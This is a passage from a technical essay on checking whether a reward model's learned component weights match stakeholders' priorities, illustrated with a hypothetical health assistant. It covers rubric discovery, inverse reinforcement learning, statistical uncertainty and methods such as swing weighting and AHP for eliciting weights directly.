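Versions X and Y have identical average weights, but they rank two answers to an urgent question in opposite order. The answers come from the earlier sections, where the dangerous one has scores of 9, 2 and 8 and the careful one has 7, 9 and 6. Version X scores the careful answer 8.1 and the dangerous one 4.7, while Version Y scores them 6.7 and 8.3. A validation that compared averages with stakeholders' weights would pass or fail both versions together.

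An evaluator should instead report weights for each type of prompt that stakeholders would want treated differently, and choose those types before looking at the weights. Within each type, the 10th and 90th percentiles are more useful than the mean alone. For safety, the most useful number is probably the share of urgent prompts on which its weight falls below an agreed floor. The evaluator should also calculate the reference ranges separately for each type, because answers to urgent questions may vary much more in safety than answers to other questions.

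Nadaf (2026) notes that ArmoRM has no single reward direction, and *reward-lens*, Nadaf's software library for inspecting reward models, defaults to a cruder average, the plain mean of the 19 objectives. That may be adequate for studying the network as a whole, but it gives every objective a weight of 1/19 and ignores the gate, so reporting it as what the model learned would be misleading.

People's weights vary with context, as ArmoRM's do. In the PRISM ratings, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics, and the penalty for refusals was smaller. A reward model that fitted those people well would need to vary its weights too.

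### Reward models with no visible components

When a reward model produces only a single number, an evaluator can still regress that number on scores for suspected components. Like the residual test, this finds only what somebody thought to include. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), by Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, describes ARGO, a method that also searches for the criteria. It looks for a written rubric that makes an AI judge choose the same responses as the reward model.

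For each pair of responses, the reward model and the AI judge, which follows the rubric, each give a probability that the first response is better. ARGO scores the rubric by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these probabilities, which the search tries to minimise. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. If the reward model's probability is 0.9, the divergence is 0 when the judge's is also 0.9, about 0.37 when it is 0.5, and about 1.76 when it is 0.1. Unlike a simple count of agreements, this score distinguishes a narrow preference from an overwhelming one.

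The search then repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. The AI judge applies each rubric to a set of response pairs, and ARGO scores the rubric by how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the rubric-writing model to make high-scoring rubrics more likely.
4. ARGO rewrites the model's instructions using what worked and what failed in the last round.

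Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models. One had learned from Population A, people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from Population B, experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. A leading rubric for Population A put relevance first, concrete deliverables such as code or lists second, and accuracy fourth. It described deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" and listed a preference for accepting the user's premise and answering confidently. The rubric for Population B put accuracy second, after giving exactly the answer requested with few extras, and favoured short refusals over invented details.

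A preference like Population A's would be alarming in the health assistant. A patient who asks for a dosing schedule would get a neat, confident one, and training would do little to discourage a wrong number in it. But the two populations also saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast between them doesn't isolate a difference in taste. Sodhi and colleagues say that the rubrics reflect both kinds of difference.

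For Population A, rubrics that ARGO trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, against about 64% for rubrics it trained on users' raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths over noise in human choices. They don't specify which labels they used to score the 64%. If they used the reward model's labels, the rubrics trained on those labels had an advantage, and if they used the raw choices, those may just be harder to predict. Either way, the 76% measures how well the rubrics describe the reward model, and guessing would score 50%.

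The percentages in a rubric can also be mistaken for learned weights. Halfway through training, a rubric for Population B gave accuracy 20% and safety 5%, but it switched to a special safety profile for medical questions, so the 5% wouldn't have applied to health advice. Later rubrics dropped most of the explicit weights, left the judge to combine the criteria, and matched the reward model better. ARGO is therefore good at finding unsuspected priorities, but much less good at producing a number to compare with a stakeholder's 0.35.

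Sodhi and colleagues list two limits. ARGO learns one rubric per domain, which is too coarse when sales reports and legal documents need different standards. It is also unclear whether training on a rubric with an unwanted criterion deleted would remove the unwanted behaviour. Another limit follows from the design, because the AI judge already has preferences about answers. If it favours accurate responses, a rubric could match the reward model without mentioning accuracy much.

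The best check is to test the reward model on edited pairs. To test the claim about deliverables, the developers could change one dose in a list to a wrong value and compare the list's score with that of a correct answer that has no list. If the reward model repeatedly scores the incorrect list higher, the finding no longer depends on the rubric.

Other methods describe the human choices instead of an existing reward model. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) builds rubrics from as few as 70 preference samples and reports performance that rivals trained reward models. Such a rubric could replace a reward model, but it can't show what a model already in use has learned. Wojtowicz and colleagues have a language model give reasons for choosing each option, condense the reasons into named dimensions, and score every option on each dimension. For chatbot responses, their 15 dimensions captured about 6% of the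 variation in the responses' text embeddings. Much of the remaining 94% may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences, but it leaves a lot of room for a short list of dimensions to miss something relevant.

The names can also be wrong. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) tests each name on 100 new pairs by asking a second AI model which response shows the named feature more strongly and comparing its answers with the feature's measured values. A name that passes describes the feature correctly, but the feature may still have little effect on the reward.

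Another option is to look inside the network, but so far this has not been very reliable. Nadaf split a reward model's score into exact contributions from its internal layers, then swapped each layer's activity between the preferred and the rejected response to see how much the score changed. Layers with larger contributions did not have larger effects when swapped. Over about 695 pairs per model, the rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

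### Weights inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain people's behaviour, without asking them to compare anything. If the reward's components are known, only their weights need to be estimated. Ikenaga and Arai (2024), in *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, estimate them from a sequence of decisions, on the grounds that decision makers' preferences are usually tacit and hard to quantify.

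Lu and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, which guesses a set of weights, trains an agent on them, and compares the agent's average total on each objective with the expert's. If the expert scores higher on safety and lower on speed than the agent, for example, the weights are wrong, and the method tries others until the totals match. Each new set of weights requires training another agent from scratch, which takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives.

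All of this relies on an assumption about the demonstrator. The simplest version is that the expert always acts optimally. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Peschl and colleagues use, relaxes this and assumes that the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its total reward:

P(course of action) ∝ exp(total reward)

In a world with random events, the formula also includes how likely those events are. It allows the expert to make mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward must be rarer than those that lose less. Real mistakes often don't follow that pattern. Suppose the health assistant learns from doctors who have three minutes to answer each online question. Their answers are short because they run out of time, but the method would infer that they value brevity. Similarly, if a doctor never mentions a drug interaction because she doesn't know about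 it, the method would treat the omission as her preference.

Lu and colleagues compared existing methods based on inverse reinforcement learning and classed them as not robust to demonstrators who act suboptimally. Their own method learns from simulated agents, including deliberately suboptimal ones, under many weightings. It can handle the kinds of error that the simulation produces, but these may not resemble the errors a tired doctor makes.

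Even a perfect demonstrator's choices don't determine the weights exactly. Suppose a doctor chooses the careful answer over the more accurate one, and the evaluator already knows that accuracy has a weight of 0.50. The choice implies that −2(0.50) + 5·safety + 1·brevity is greater than zero. Since the safety and brevity weights must add up to 0.50, any safety weight above 0.125 is consistent with the choice. Narrowing that range requires choices from a variety of situations, including some where the doctor finds the two answers almost equally good.

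An experiment in *MORAL* shows a related problem. Peschl and colleagues put an agent in a small simulated building with a fire extinguisher to operate and six lost people to escort out. A simulated expert answered 25 comparisons by preferring whichever run saved more people, considering time at the extinguisher only to break ties. With the learned weights, the agent correctly saved everyone and then used the extinguisher as much as possible. But the weights imply a trade-off between saving people and fighting the fire, which the expert's rule did not allow. They could therefore produce the wrong behaviour in another building, where a little more fire-fighting meant saving one fewer person.

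The components that the weights apply to also need checking. When several experts give demonstrations, *MORAL* learns a separate reward from each expert and then weights those rewards. Each weight measures how closely to follow that expert, so it can't be compared with anyone's weight on safety.

### Correlation, narrow variation and labelling artefacts

The most common reason to distrust a fitted weight is that its component is correlated with another. If accurate answers are nearly always safe, few cases in the data can show whether raters were rewarding accuracy or safety. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which fits a logistic model to the preferences of language models, warns that such a model may move weight from one feature to a highly correlated one that predicts better.

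The variance inflation factor measures how much precision this costs. For two components whose differences have correlation r, it is

1 / (1 − r²)

When two features have a correlation of r = 0.9, the variance of each estimated weight is 1 / (1 − r²), or about 5.3, times what it would be without the correlation. The standard error grows by the square root of that, about 2.3. The formula is exact for linear regression and a good approximation for logistic regression. Suppose that without the correlation, the estimated safety weight would be 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05, for a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.30. With the correlation, the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.42, and the evaluator can't tell whether safety matters a great deal or not at all. Getting the original precision back would take about 5.3 times as many comparisons.

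The combined weight of two such components is usually much more certain than either weight alone, because when one estimate is too high the other tends to be too low. If stakeholders don't need separate weights, the evaluator can report the total. Otherwise the developers can collect pairs in which each answer is better on a different component, such as an accurate but reckless answer and a vague but harmless one.

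Correlation makes per-unit weights noisier but doesn't necessarily shift them in one direction. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) reports an experiment in which 14 people made judgments under three different patterns of correlation between cues. Their per-unit weights didn't change significantly, while standardised weights and simple correlations did. Fourteen people is a small sample for detecting change, but the result supports recovering per-unit weights first and adjusting for range afterwards. It also calls for caution with the PRISM figures, which are per standard deviation. If all responses in a dataset had similar lengths, the same people would seem to care less about length.

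A component that hardly varies causes the same uncertainty, as it did in the residual test. The standard error of a weight is inversely proportional to the spread of the component's differences, so if safety differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points instead of 2, the error is four times as large. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. An evaluator should do the same and, if the data couldn't measure a weight, report it as unknown rather than zero.

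Labelling artefacts are more dangerous because more data won't remove them and they won't show up in the intervals. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a public site where people vote between chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while annotators in two other datasets dislike them. A model fitted to LMArena votes could have a precise negative weight on refusals that comes from who uses the site and why. Relabelling the harmful examples made the model much safer with no loss of general performance.

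### Intervals from whole prompts or raters

Standard regression output understates the uncertainty because it treats every comparison as independent. If 50 people each make 40 comparisons, the data has 2,000 rows, but one person's dislike of long answers appears in 40 of them. Comparisons that share a prompt aren't independent either.

Resampling whole raters deals with this. The evaluator draws 50 raters at random from the 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each rater's comparisons together. The evaluator then refits the model, rescales the weights to sum to one, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each weight is its interval. Resampling prompts works the same way, and is the method to use when the labels come from a single reward model, since there are no raters to draw. When there are many raters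 and they share prompts, it is sensible to run both versions and report the wider interval. Neither version is reliable with only a handful of raters.

Each resample should repeat every estimate the evaluator made from the data. Chen and colleagues did this for part of their analysis, resampling participants 200 times and each time rebuilding their measures of the responses as well as refitting the final model. For a method such as ARGO, the equivalent is to repeat the rubric search on resampled prompts and count how often deliverables still rank above accuracy. This would take a lot of computation, but a single search can't show how much the rubric would vary from sample to sample.

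Intervals for individual raters' weights will be very wide. Participants in PRISM held a median of six conversations, and Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people but could estimate any one person's weights only poorly. Using personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone together improved them by 1.11 points.

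### Weights chosen for predictive accuracy

A weight can be precise, stable and free of artefacts and still not express importance if the procedure that set it was designed for something else. ENCORE, a method for combining safety scores, is a clear example. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate responses on ten safety rules, such as privacy and discrimination, and measured the entropy of each rule's ratings. Entropy is low when most ratings fall on one value and highest when they spread evenly over all of them. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate at identifying the response that people preferred, with a correlation between entropy and accuracy of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another.

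Li and colleagues therefore gave each rule k a weight that falls as its entropy H rises:

wk = exp(−Hk/τ) / (sum of exp(−Hj/τ) over all rules j)

The constant τ, set to 2 in the paper, controls how strong the penalty is. A rule that gives 90% of responses one mark and 10% another has an entropy of 0.33, while a rule that spreads its marks evenly over five values has an entropy of 1.61. If these were the only two rules, their weights would be about 0.66 and 0.34.

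This method predicts choices well. On the safety part of RewardBench, ENCORE scored 88.5%, against 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a gating network like ArmoRM's. But the formula's only input is the spread of an AI system's ratings, so the weights would stay the same even if every patient and doctor reversed their priorities. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, though it could never affect a choice.

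Li and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why ordinary training would do something similar. It shows that the weight on a "maximally entropic" rule stays near zero if it starts there. In the theorem, however, "maximally entropic" means that the rule doesn't score better responses above worse ones, which is different from having evenly spread scores. A rule that gave 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one would have the highest entropy possible with two scores, and it would always identify the preferred response. The theorem therefore supports the less surprising claim that training ignores uninformative scores.

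That claim matters for any weight fitted to predict choices, including those from the logistic model. If the health assistant's safety scorer is erratic, its scores will predict raters' choices badly and the fitted weight on safety will fall, however much the raters care about safety. Predictive accuracy is also a weak guide to which weighting is right. Random weights scored 84.2% in the same ENCORE test, only 4.3 points below the best method, so very different weightings can predict the same choices almost equally well. Anyone inclined to read a low learned weight as a low priority should first check the component's scorer against stakeholders' direct ratings, as in the matching step.

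## Asking stakeholders for weights directly

An evaluator needs stakeholders' weights to compare with the learned ones, and the simplest way to get them is to ask. Each method below uses a different question, but the resulting weights are all supposed to mean the same thing. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) defines a weight as the importance of improving a criterion from its worst level to its best, relative to doing the same for the other criteria. In the first section's terms, these are range-adjusted weights.

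We can extend the hypothetical health assistant example by adding a panel of doctors and patients. We assume the panel answers as one person, because combining the answers of people who disagree is a separate problem.

### Points and ratings

In direct point allocation, each person divides 100 points among the criteria according to their importance, and dividing by 100 gives the weights. This takes about a minute and needs almost no explanation, but people interpret "importance" differently. A doctor might give accuracy 70 points because wrong medical advice is terrible, forgetting that every answer under comparison scores at least 6 on accuracy. Direct allocation suits surveys too short for a better method, provided the evaluator prints the range of scores beside each criterion.

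SMART, short for simple multi-attribute rating technique, starts with a ranking. People rank the improvements from worst level to best, give the least important one 10 points, and score the others upwards from there. Each weight is the criterion's points divided by the total:

weight = points for this criterion / points for all criteria

If the panel gave brevity 10 points, safety 40 and accuracy 50, the weights would be 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. SMART works best when one criterion is clearly the least important and people find it natural to say how many times more important the others are.

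### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the question put to the panel includes each component's range. The panel imagines an answer at the bottom of every range, scoring 6 for accuracy, 2 for safety and 3 for brevity, and chooses the component it would most like to move to the top of its range. It gives that improvement 100 points. The panel then chooses the next most valuable improvement, gives it up to 100 points, and repeats this for the remaining components.

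| Improvement | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from 6 to 9 | 100 | 100 / 200 = 0.50 |
| Safety from 2 to 10 | 80 | 80 / 200 = 0.40 |
| Brevity from 3 to 8 | 20 | 20 / 200 = 0.10 |

A score of 80 means the whole improvement in safety is worth 80% as much as the whole improvement in accuracy. The panel can only judge this if it knows what the ends of the ranges look like. In *Prioritising Data Items for Business Analytics*, Pape (2020) used swing weighting to find out which decisions in a human resources department deserve the best data, and described every swing as a move from the average organisation to the top 10%. For the health assistant, the evaluator could show the panel a real answer that scores 2 for safety and another that scores 10.

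People often can't settle on a single number, but a range can be enough. In *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021) adapted swing weighting for a crayfish expert who had to balance the cost of removing an invasive species against the damage that removal would do. They accepted upper and lower bounds on his values and looked for options that performed badly throughout that range. If the health panel said only that safety deserved between 70 and 90 points, its weight would lie between 70/190 = 0.37 and 90/210 = 0.43. That interval reflects the panel's uncertainty better than 0.40 does, and it may be narrow enough to show whether the learned weight matches the panel's preferences.

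Swing weighting is a good default for reward components because it takes a few minutes and stakeholders can't answer properly without looking at each component's range.

### Trade-off weighting

In trade-off weighting, people compare two hypothetical answers that differ on only two components and, without ever stating a weight, adjust one score until they judge the answers equally good.

The panel might start with answer A, which scores 9 for accuracy and 2 for safety, and answer B, which scores 6 for accuracy and 10 for safety. Both have the same brevity. The panel prefers A, so the evaluator lowers A's accuracy until the panel can't choose. Suppose this happens at 8.4. A's advantage in accuracy is then 2.4 points out of a range of 3, or 0.8 of the range, and B's advantage in safety is the whole range, so

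0.8 × accuracy weight = 1 × safety weight

A similar comparison between accuracy and brevity might balance when A's accuracy is 6.6, which makes the brevity weight 0.2 times the accuracy weight. Since the three weights sum to one, accuracy gets 1 / (1 + 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.50, safety 0.40 and brevity 0.10. Two comparisons are enough to set three weights, and a third, between safety and brevity, checks whether they are consistent.

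This calculation assumes that every point of accuracy is worth the same. If the panel thought that going from 6 to 8.4 was worth 90% as much as going from 6 to 9, the same answer would make the safety weight 0.9 times the accuracy weight. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) compares five methods and notes that the shape of the value scale affects the weights only in this one.

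Trade-off questions are also hard to answer. Of 373 people who answered them for Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 35 lowered an adjustable score to its minimum. This would mean, for example, rating a job with the highest possible salary and the worst career prospects no better than a job with the worst of both, which gives salary a weight of zero. Probably few of them meant that. Trade-off weighting is therefore best for a few high-stakes comparisons, with an interviewer present to check that people mean their answers.

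### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), people compare criteria two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). The standard question doesn't include the criteria's ranges, so the evaluator has to add them: "Which is more important, raising accuracy from 6 to 9 or raising safety from 2 to 10?"

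The panel says that accuracy beats safety by 2, accuracy beats brevity by 5, and safety beats brevity by 4. The evaluator enters these in a matrix, with the reciprocal of each judgment in the opposite cell:

| | Accuracy | Safety | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Safety | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| Brevity | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1 |

The usual way to get the weights is to find the matrix's principal eigenvector, the list of positive weights w that keeps its proportions when the matrix A multiplies it:

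A·w = λmax·w

With three criteria, a shortcut gives exactly the same weights. Multiplying the numbers in each row and taking the cube root gives 2.15, 1.26 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 3.78, gives weights of 0.57 for accuracy, 0.33 for safety and 0.10 for brevity.

AHP makes sense when people find it easier to compare two things than to score a whole list, and when the evaluator wants a built-in check for contradictions. However, n criteria require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so three criteria need 3 and ten need 45. Wolny (2025), in *Comparison of Key Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, warns that as comparisons increase, they can tire people and make their judgments inconsistent.

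### What the consistency ratio measures

The panel's three answers aren't quite consistent. If accuracy is twice as important as safety, and safety is four times as important as brevity, accuracy should be eight times as important as brevity, but the panel said five.

The consistency ratio measures the size of such contradictions. When n criteria have perfectly consistent judgments, every entry in the matrix is the ratio of two weights, and multiplying the matrix by the weights gives exactly n times the weights. So λmax equals n. Any contradiction pushes λmax above n, and the consistency index (CI) spreads the excess over n − 1:

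CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1)

For the panel, λmax is about 3.025, so CI is 0.025 / 2 = 0.012. The consistency ratio is CI divided by the random index, which is the average CI of several hundred matrices filled in at random. The random index for three criteria is usually about 0.58, so the panel's consistency ratio is about 0.02, well below the conventional limit of 0.1.

But the ratio only shows whether the judgments agree with one another. Suppose a second panel gave the opposite answer every time, with safety beating accuracy by 2, brevity beating accuracy by 5 and brevity beating safety by 4. Its weights would be 0.12 for accuracy, 0.20 for safety and 0.68 for brevity, but its consistency ratio would be the same as the first panel's. A panel that misunderstood "safety" or ignored the ranges could also pass. Calling everything equally important is the surest way to pass. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's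 experiment, all 36 people whose trade-off answers were perfectly consistent had rated everything equally important.

Answers that fail the consistency check aren't necessarily useless either. In *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?*, Ishizaka and Siraj (2018) had people rank five campus coffee shops with decision software, and only 8 of the 45 AHP users who reported their consistency ratio had one below 0.1. Ishizaka and Siraj found no significant link between consistency and whether the software helped, and concluded that the limit should be much higher. That conclusion goes too far, because only 3 of the 34 people in the test at the 0.1 limit were consistent. A high ratio is still a good reason to go back to the person, show them the contradiction and ask which answer they would change.

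### Best-worst comparison and ranks

Best-worst comparison needs fewer questions than AHP. People choose the most important (best) and least important (worst) criteria, then use the 1–9 scale to compare the best with each of the others and each of the others with the worst. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) describes a version that finds the weights by solving a small optimisation problem. If someone says that the best criterion B is a times as important as criterion j, the error is the distance of wB − a·wj from zero. Errors for comparisons with the worst criterion are defined similarly, and the chosen weights minimise the largest error.

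With three criteria, best-worst comparison uses the same comparisons as AHP, and the panel's answers give weights of 0.575, 0.325 and 0.10. With ten criteria, it needs 17 comparisons instead of AHP's 45, which makes it useful for long lists of criteria.

Some people can rank criteria but balk at numbers. Rank-order centroid weights turn a ranking of n criteria into numbers by averaging all the weightings that agree with it. The criterion in position i gets

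wi = (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + ... + 1/n) / n

For three criteria, the weights are always 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. A panel that thought accuracy mattered slightly more than safety would get the same numbers as one that thought it mattered ten times as much, so these weights are best used as a fallback or a rough check on another method.

### How far the methods agree

Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weight the criteria for choosing a nuclear waste site in the United States. They used four methods: ratio weighting (essentially SMART), swing weighting, trade-off weighting and pricing out, in which people put a money value on improvements. Borcherding and colleagues checked whether each person's rankings and numbers agreed within a method, whether different methods gave similar weights, and whether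 the weights resembled those of managers at the Department of Energy.

No method did well on all three criteria: internal consistency, agreement with other methods, and agreement with the managers' weights. Trade-off weighting was the least internally consistent. Ratio and swing weighting were quite consistent and agreed fairly well with other methods, but matched the managers' weights poorly. Pricing out matched the managers' weights best but agreed least with the other methods. Borcherding and colleagues recommended trade-off weighting with careful interactive questioning, together with pricing out.

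Matching the managers is a debatable test, though. The managers knew more about nuclear waste than most people, but the participants may have had different priorities, and validating the health assistant is meant to reveal such differences. The two easiest methods can agree with each other and still disagree with an outside standard, and that finding does apply to the health assistant.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen ran a larger experiment over the internet. Their 407 participants, mostly students, each thought of three jobs they might take and chose two to five criteria for judging them, such as salary or job security. Everyone then weighted their criteria by direct rating (with no fixed total of points), SMART, swing weighting, trade-off weighting and AHP, in random order.

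For 69% of participants, all five methods ranked the same job first, and for 56% they ranked all three jobs in the same order. The weights differed more than the rankings. On average, participants using direct rating, swing weighting or trade-off weighting made their top criterion 1.2 to 1.6 times as important as the second. SMART gave slightly higher ratios, and AHP on its usual scale gave about 3.8.

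Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute this to people choosing their answers from a limited set of numbers. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, and in SMART 44% did. Someone who gives two criteria 100 and 80 points might add a third at 50, so the ratio between the highest and lowest weight grows with the length of the list even if no opinion has changed. In AHP, some participants used the ordinary scale and others used a "balanced" one that attached different numbers to the same phrases, so that "strongly more important" meant 2.33 instead of 5. Both groups chose each phrase about equally often, so they seem to have ignored the numbers and responded to the words.

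The same thing happens to the health panel. Its swing points put accuracy at 100/80 = 1.25 times safety, 5 times brevity, and safety at 4 times brevity. The AHP answers are identical except that the ordinary scale has nothing between 1 and 2, so the panel had to round 1.25 to one or the other. It chose 2, and that alone moved the weights from 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10. Had the panel marked the same three positions on the balanced scale, their values would have been 1.22, 2.33 and 1.86:

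| Method | Accuracy | Safety | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| AHP, ordinary scale | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Best-worst comparison | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Ranks only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The order of the criteria never changes, but the safety weight ranges from 0.28 to 0.40, and the brevity weight nearly doubles between the two AHP scales. A gap of 0.05 between a learned weight and an elicited one could easily be due to the scale.

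Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that practitioners can use any method, as long as they use more than one. That advice is a little too lenient for reward weights. Methods that produce the same favourite among three jobs agree only in a weak sense, and training will push the assistant towards whatever kind of answer the weights favour, including kinds that nobody has compared. The participants also used all five methods in one sitting and probably reused some of their numbers, which would make the methods look more alike than they are.

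Ishizaka and Siraj avoided that problem by giving each person only one method. Each of their three groups weighted the same six criteria for a coffee shop. Good location got an average weight of 18.5% with AHP and 20.4% with SMART, but 38.8% with MACBETH, in which people describe differences in attractiveness with phrases from "very weak" to "extreme". The groups had similar backgrounds, so the method is the most likely cause of the difference.

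### Four biases in stated weights

As mentioned in the first section, people tend to adjust weights too little when a range changes. This tendency is stronger with some methods than with others. As Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report, it was especially bad with SMART, and Fischer found that swing and trade-off weights followed the ranges better than direct ratings did. Just displaying the ranges may not help much. When Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed the ranges to some AHP users and hid them from others, the two groups' weights did not differ, although everyone had already seen the ranges while using other methods.

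An evaluator can test whether a panel adjusts its weights to the range of outcomes by changing a range. If the panel gives 80 points to raising safety from 2 to 10, and every point of safety is worth the same, raising it from 2 to 6 should get 40. A panel that still says 80 has doubled the value of a point of safety. The evaluator should show the panel both answers and ask which one it meant.

Splitting bias is the tendency to give a criterion more weight when it is split into several smaller ones. Suppose the evaluator replaces safety with "correct doses" and "no dangerous drug combinations". To be consistent, the panel should divide safety's 80 points between them. But someone who thinks both are fairly important might give them 70 and 60, which would raise safety's share from 0.40 to 130/250 = 0.52. Pöyhönen found that splitting does change individual people's weights. Earlier studies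 had shown this only for group averages, which don't establish what any one person did. She attributes the bias to the same habit as before, using numbers mainly to show the order of the criteria. An extra criterion then adds points without reducing the points given to the others, so their weights fall when all the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

One remedy is to weight the criteria twice. In the flat version, people weight all the detailed criteria together. In the hierarchical version, they first weight safety against accuracy and brevity, then divide safety's weight between doses and drug combinations. If safety's total differs between the two versions, the evaluator asks the person to reconcile them. Pöyhönen also reports an experiment in which people who understood the weighting method better showed less bias, so explaining splitting to the panel before it starts is worthwhile.

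Equalising bias is the tendency to spread weights too evenly. In Schoemaker and Waid's *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights in Additive Utility Models* (1982), direct ratings produced a narrower spread of weights than the other methods. This doesn't prove that the ratings were biased, since nobody knew how wide the right spread was. The best evidence comes from a task with known answers, described in Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei's *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (2026). People using SMART and swing weighting gave too much weight to the less important items and too little to the more important ones. However, the bias doesn't reliably appear in real applications, and some people do care about several things equally.

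To check whether a stakeholder weights accuracy and safety equally, the evaluator can show them what equal weights imply. An answer scoring 9 for accuracy and 2 for safety would be as good as an equally brief one scoring 6 and 5. Anyone who clearly prefers one of those answers doesn't weight accuracy and safety equally.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. SMART starts from 10 and swing weighting starts from 100. Rezaei and colleagues tested the effect on 146 university students in Tehran, who weighted cost, time, environmental friendliness and comfort for a journey across the city. About 55% of participants gave scores below 50 in SMART, compared with about 17% in swing weighting. Among the 108 who named the same most and least important criteria with both methods, the most important criterion had an average weight of 0.42 with SMART and 0.36 with swing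 weighting, while the least important averaged 0.07 with SMART and 0.13 with swing weighting. The same person can therefore seem to care nearly twice as much about a minor criterion because the scoring started from 100 instead of 10.

Rezaei and colleagues suggest best-worst comparison as a remedy, which compares the criteria with both the most important and the least important one. In their experiment it gave the top criterion an average weight of 0.56, higher than either of the other methods did, and they take the wider spread of weights as a sign of less bias. But best-worst comparison uses the same 1–9 scale as AHP, and Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's results suggest that this scale produces large ratios by itself. The wider spread might therefore be closer to the truth or might overshoot it, and Rezaei and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the true weights in a problem like this.

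Trade-off weighting also has an anchor, which is the criterion the evaluator chooses to compare with all the others. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people to weight three features of an apartment, and found that the results depended on whether this reference was the most or the least important feature. Using both features as references reduced the bias. For the health panel, that means adding a comparison between safety and brevity to the two comparisons that involve accuracy.

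### A protocol for asking

None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone, but their weaknesses differ, and combining them can catch most of those weaknesses in well under an hour. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants took about 30 minutes on average to complete all five methods.

1. **State the ranges.** Give the worst and best score for each component and show a real answer at each end. Have people explain the difference in their own words before they give any numbers.
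2. **Use two methods.** Start with swing weighting, then ask trade-off questions about the same improvements, without showing the earlier points. If half the participants do them in the opposite order, the evaluator can see whether the first method influences the second.
3. **Repeat some questions.** Ask one comparison again near the end, ask another with a shorter range, and include at least one trade-off that the other answers already imply. If the panel balanced a full gain in safety against accuracy of 8.4 the first time and 7.5 the second, safety's importance relative to accuracy has dropped from 0.8 to 0.5, and the evaluator should report that whole interval unless the panel can say which answer was a mistake.
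4. **Show people the implied trade-offs and let them revise.** Keep both the original and the revised weights, with the reason for each change.

In the last step, the evaluator divides each swing weight by its attribute's range. The panel's weights give 0.50/3 = 0.167 for a point of accuracy, 0.40/8 = 0.05 for a point of safety and 0.10/5 = 0.02 for a point of brevity. One point of accuracy is worth about 3.3 points of safety, and one point of brevity is worth 0.4 points of safety. The panel can check these rates against particular answers much more easily than a swing weight such as 0.40.

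People may defer to a computer, so the evaluator should let them judge the implications of their weights for themselves. About half of Ishizaka and Siraj's participants ended up with a ranking closer to the software's than to their own first attempt, and only 38 of 145 stayed closer to their own. Ishizaka and Siraj count this as evidence that the software helped, but it could equally be evidence that people trust an official-looking result. The evaluator can remove most of the pressure to defer by showing the panel two answers and asking which is better before revealing which one its weights favour.

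The matching section's two answers were a careful one scoring 7, 9 and 6 and a dangerous one scoring 9, 2 and 8. Counting each score from the bottom of its range, the panel's weights give the careful answer 0.17 + 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.58 and the dangerous one 0.50 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.60. The panel would surely choose the careful answer, and might first try raising safety from 80 points to 86, just enough to reverse the result. Even then, a slightly less careful answer, scoring 8 for safety, would lose to the dangerous one. If the panel believes that no gain in accuracy can excuse dangerous advice, that view is a veto, and the evaluator should record it separately and leave the weights at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for the trade-offs the panel is willing to make.

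## Inferring stakeholder weights from their choices

A patient who can't say how many points of safety a point of accuracy is worth can still read two answers and say which she would rather get. An evaluator can infer her weights from enough of these choices, using the same logistic model that recovers weights from training data.

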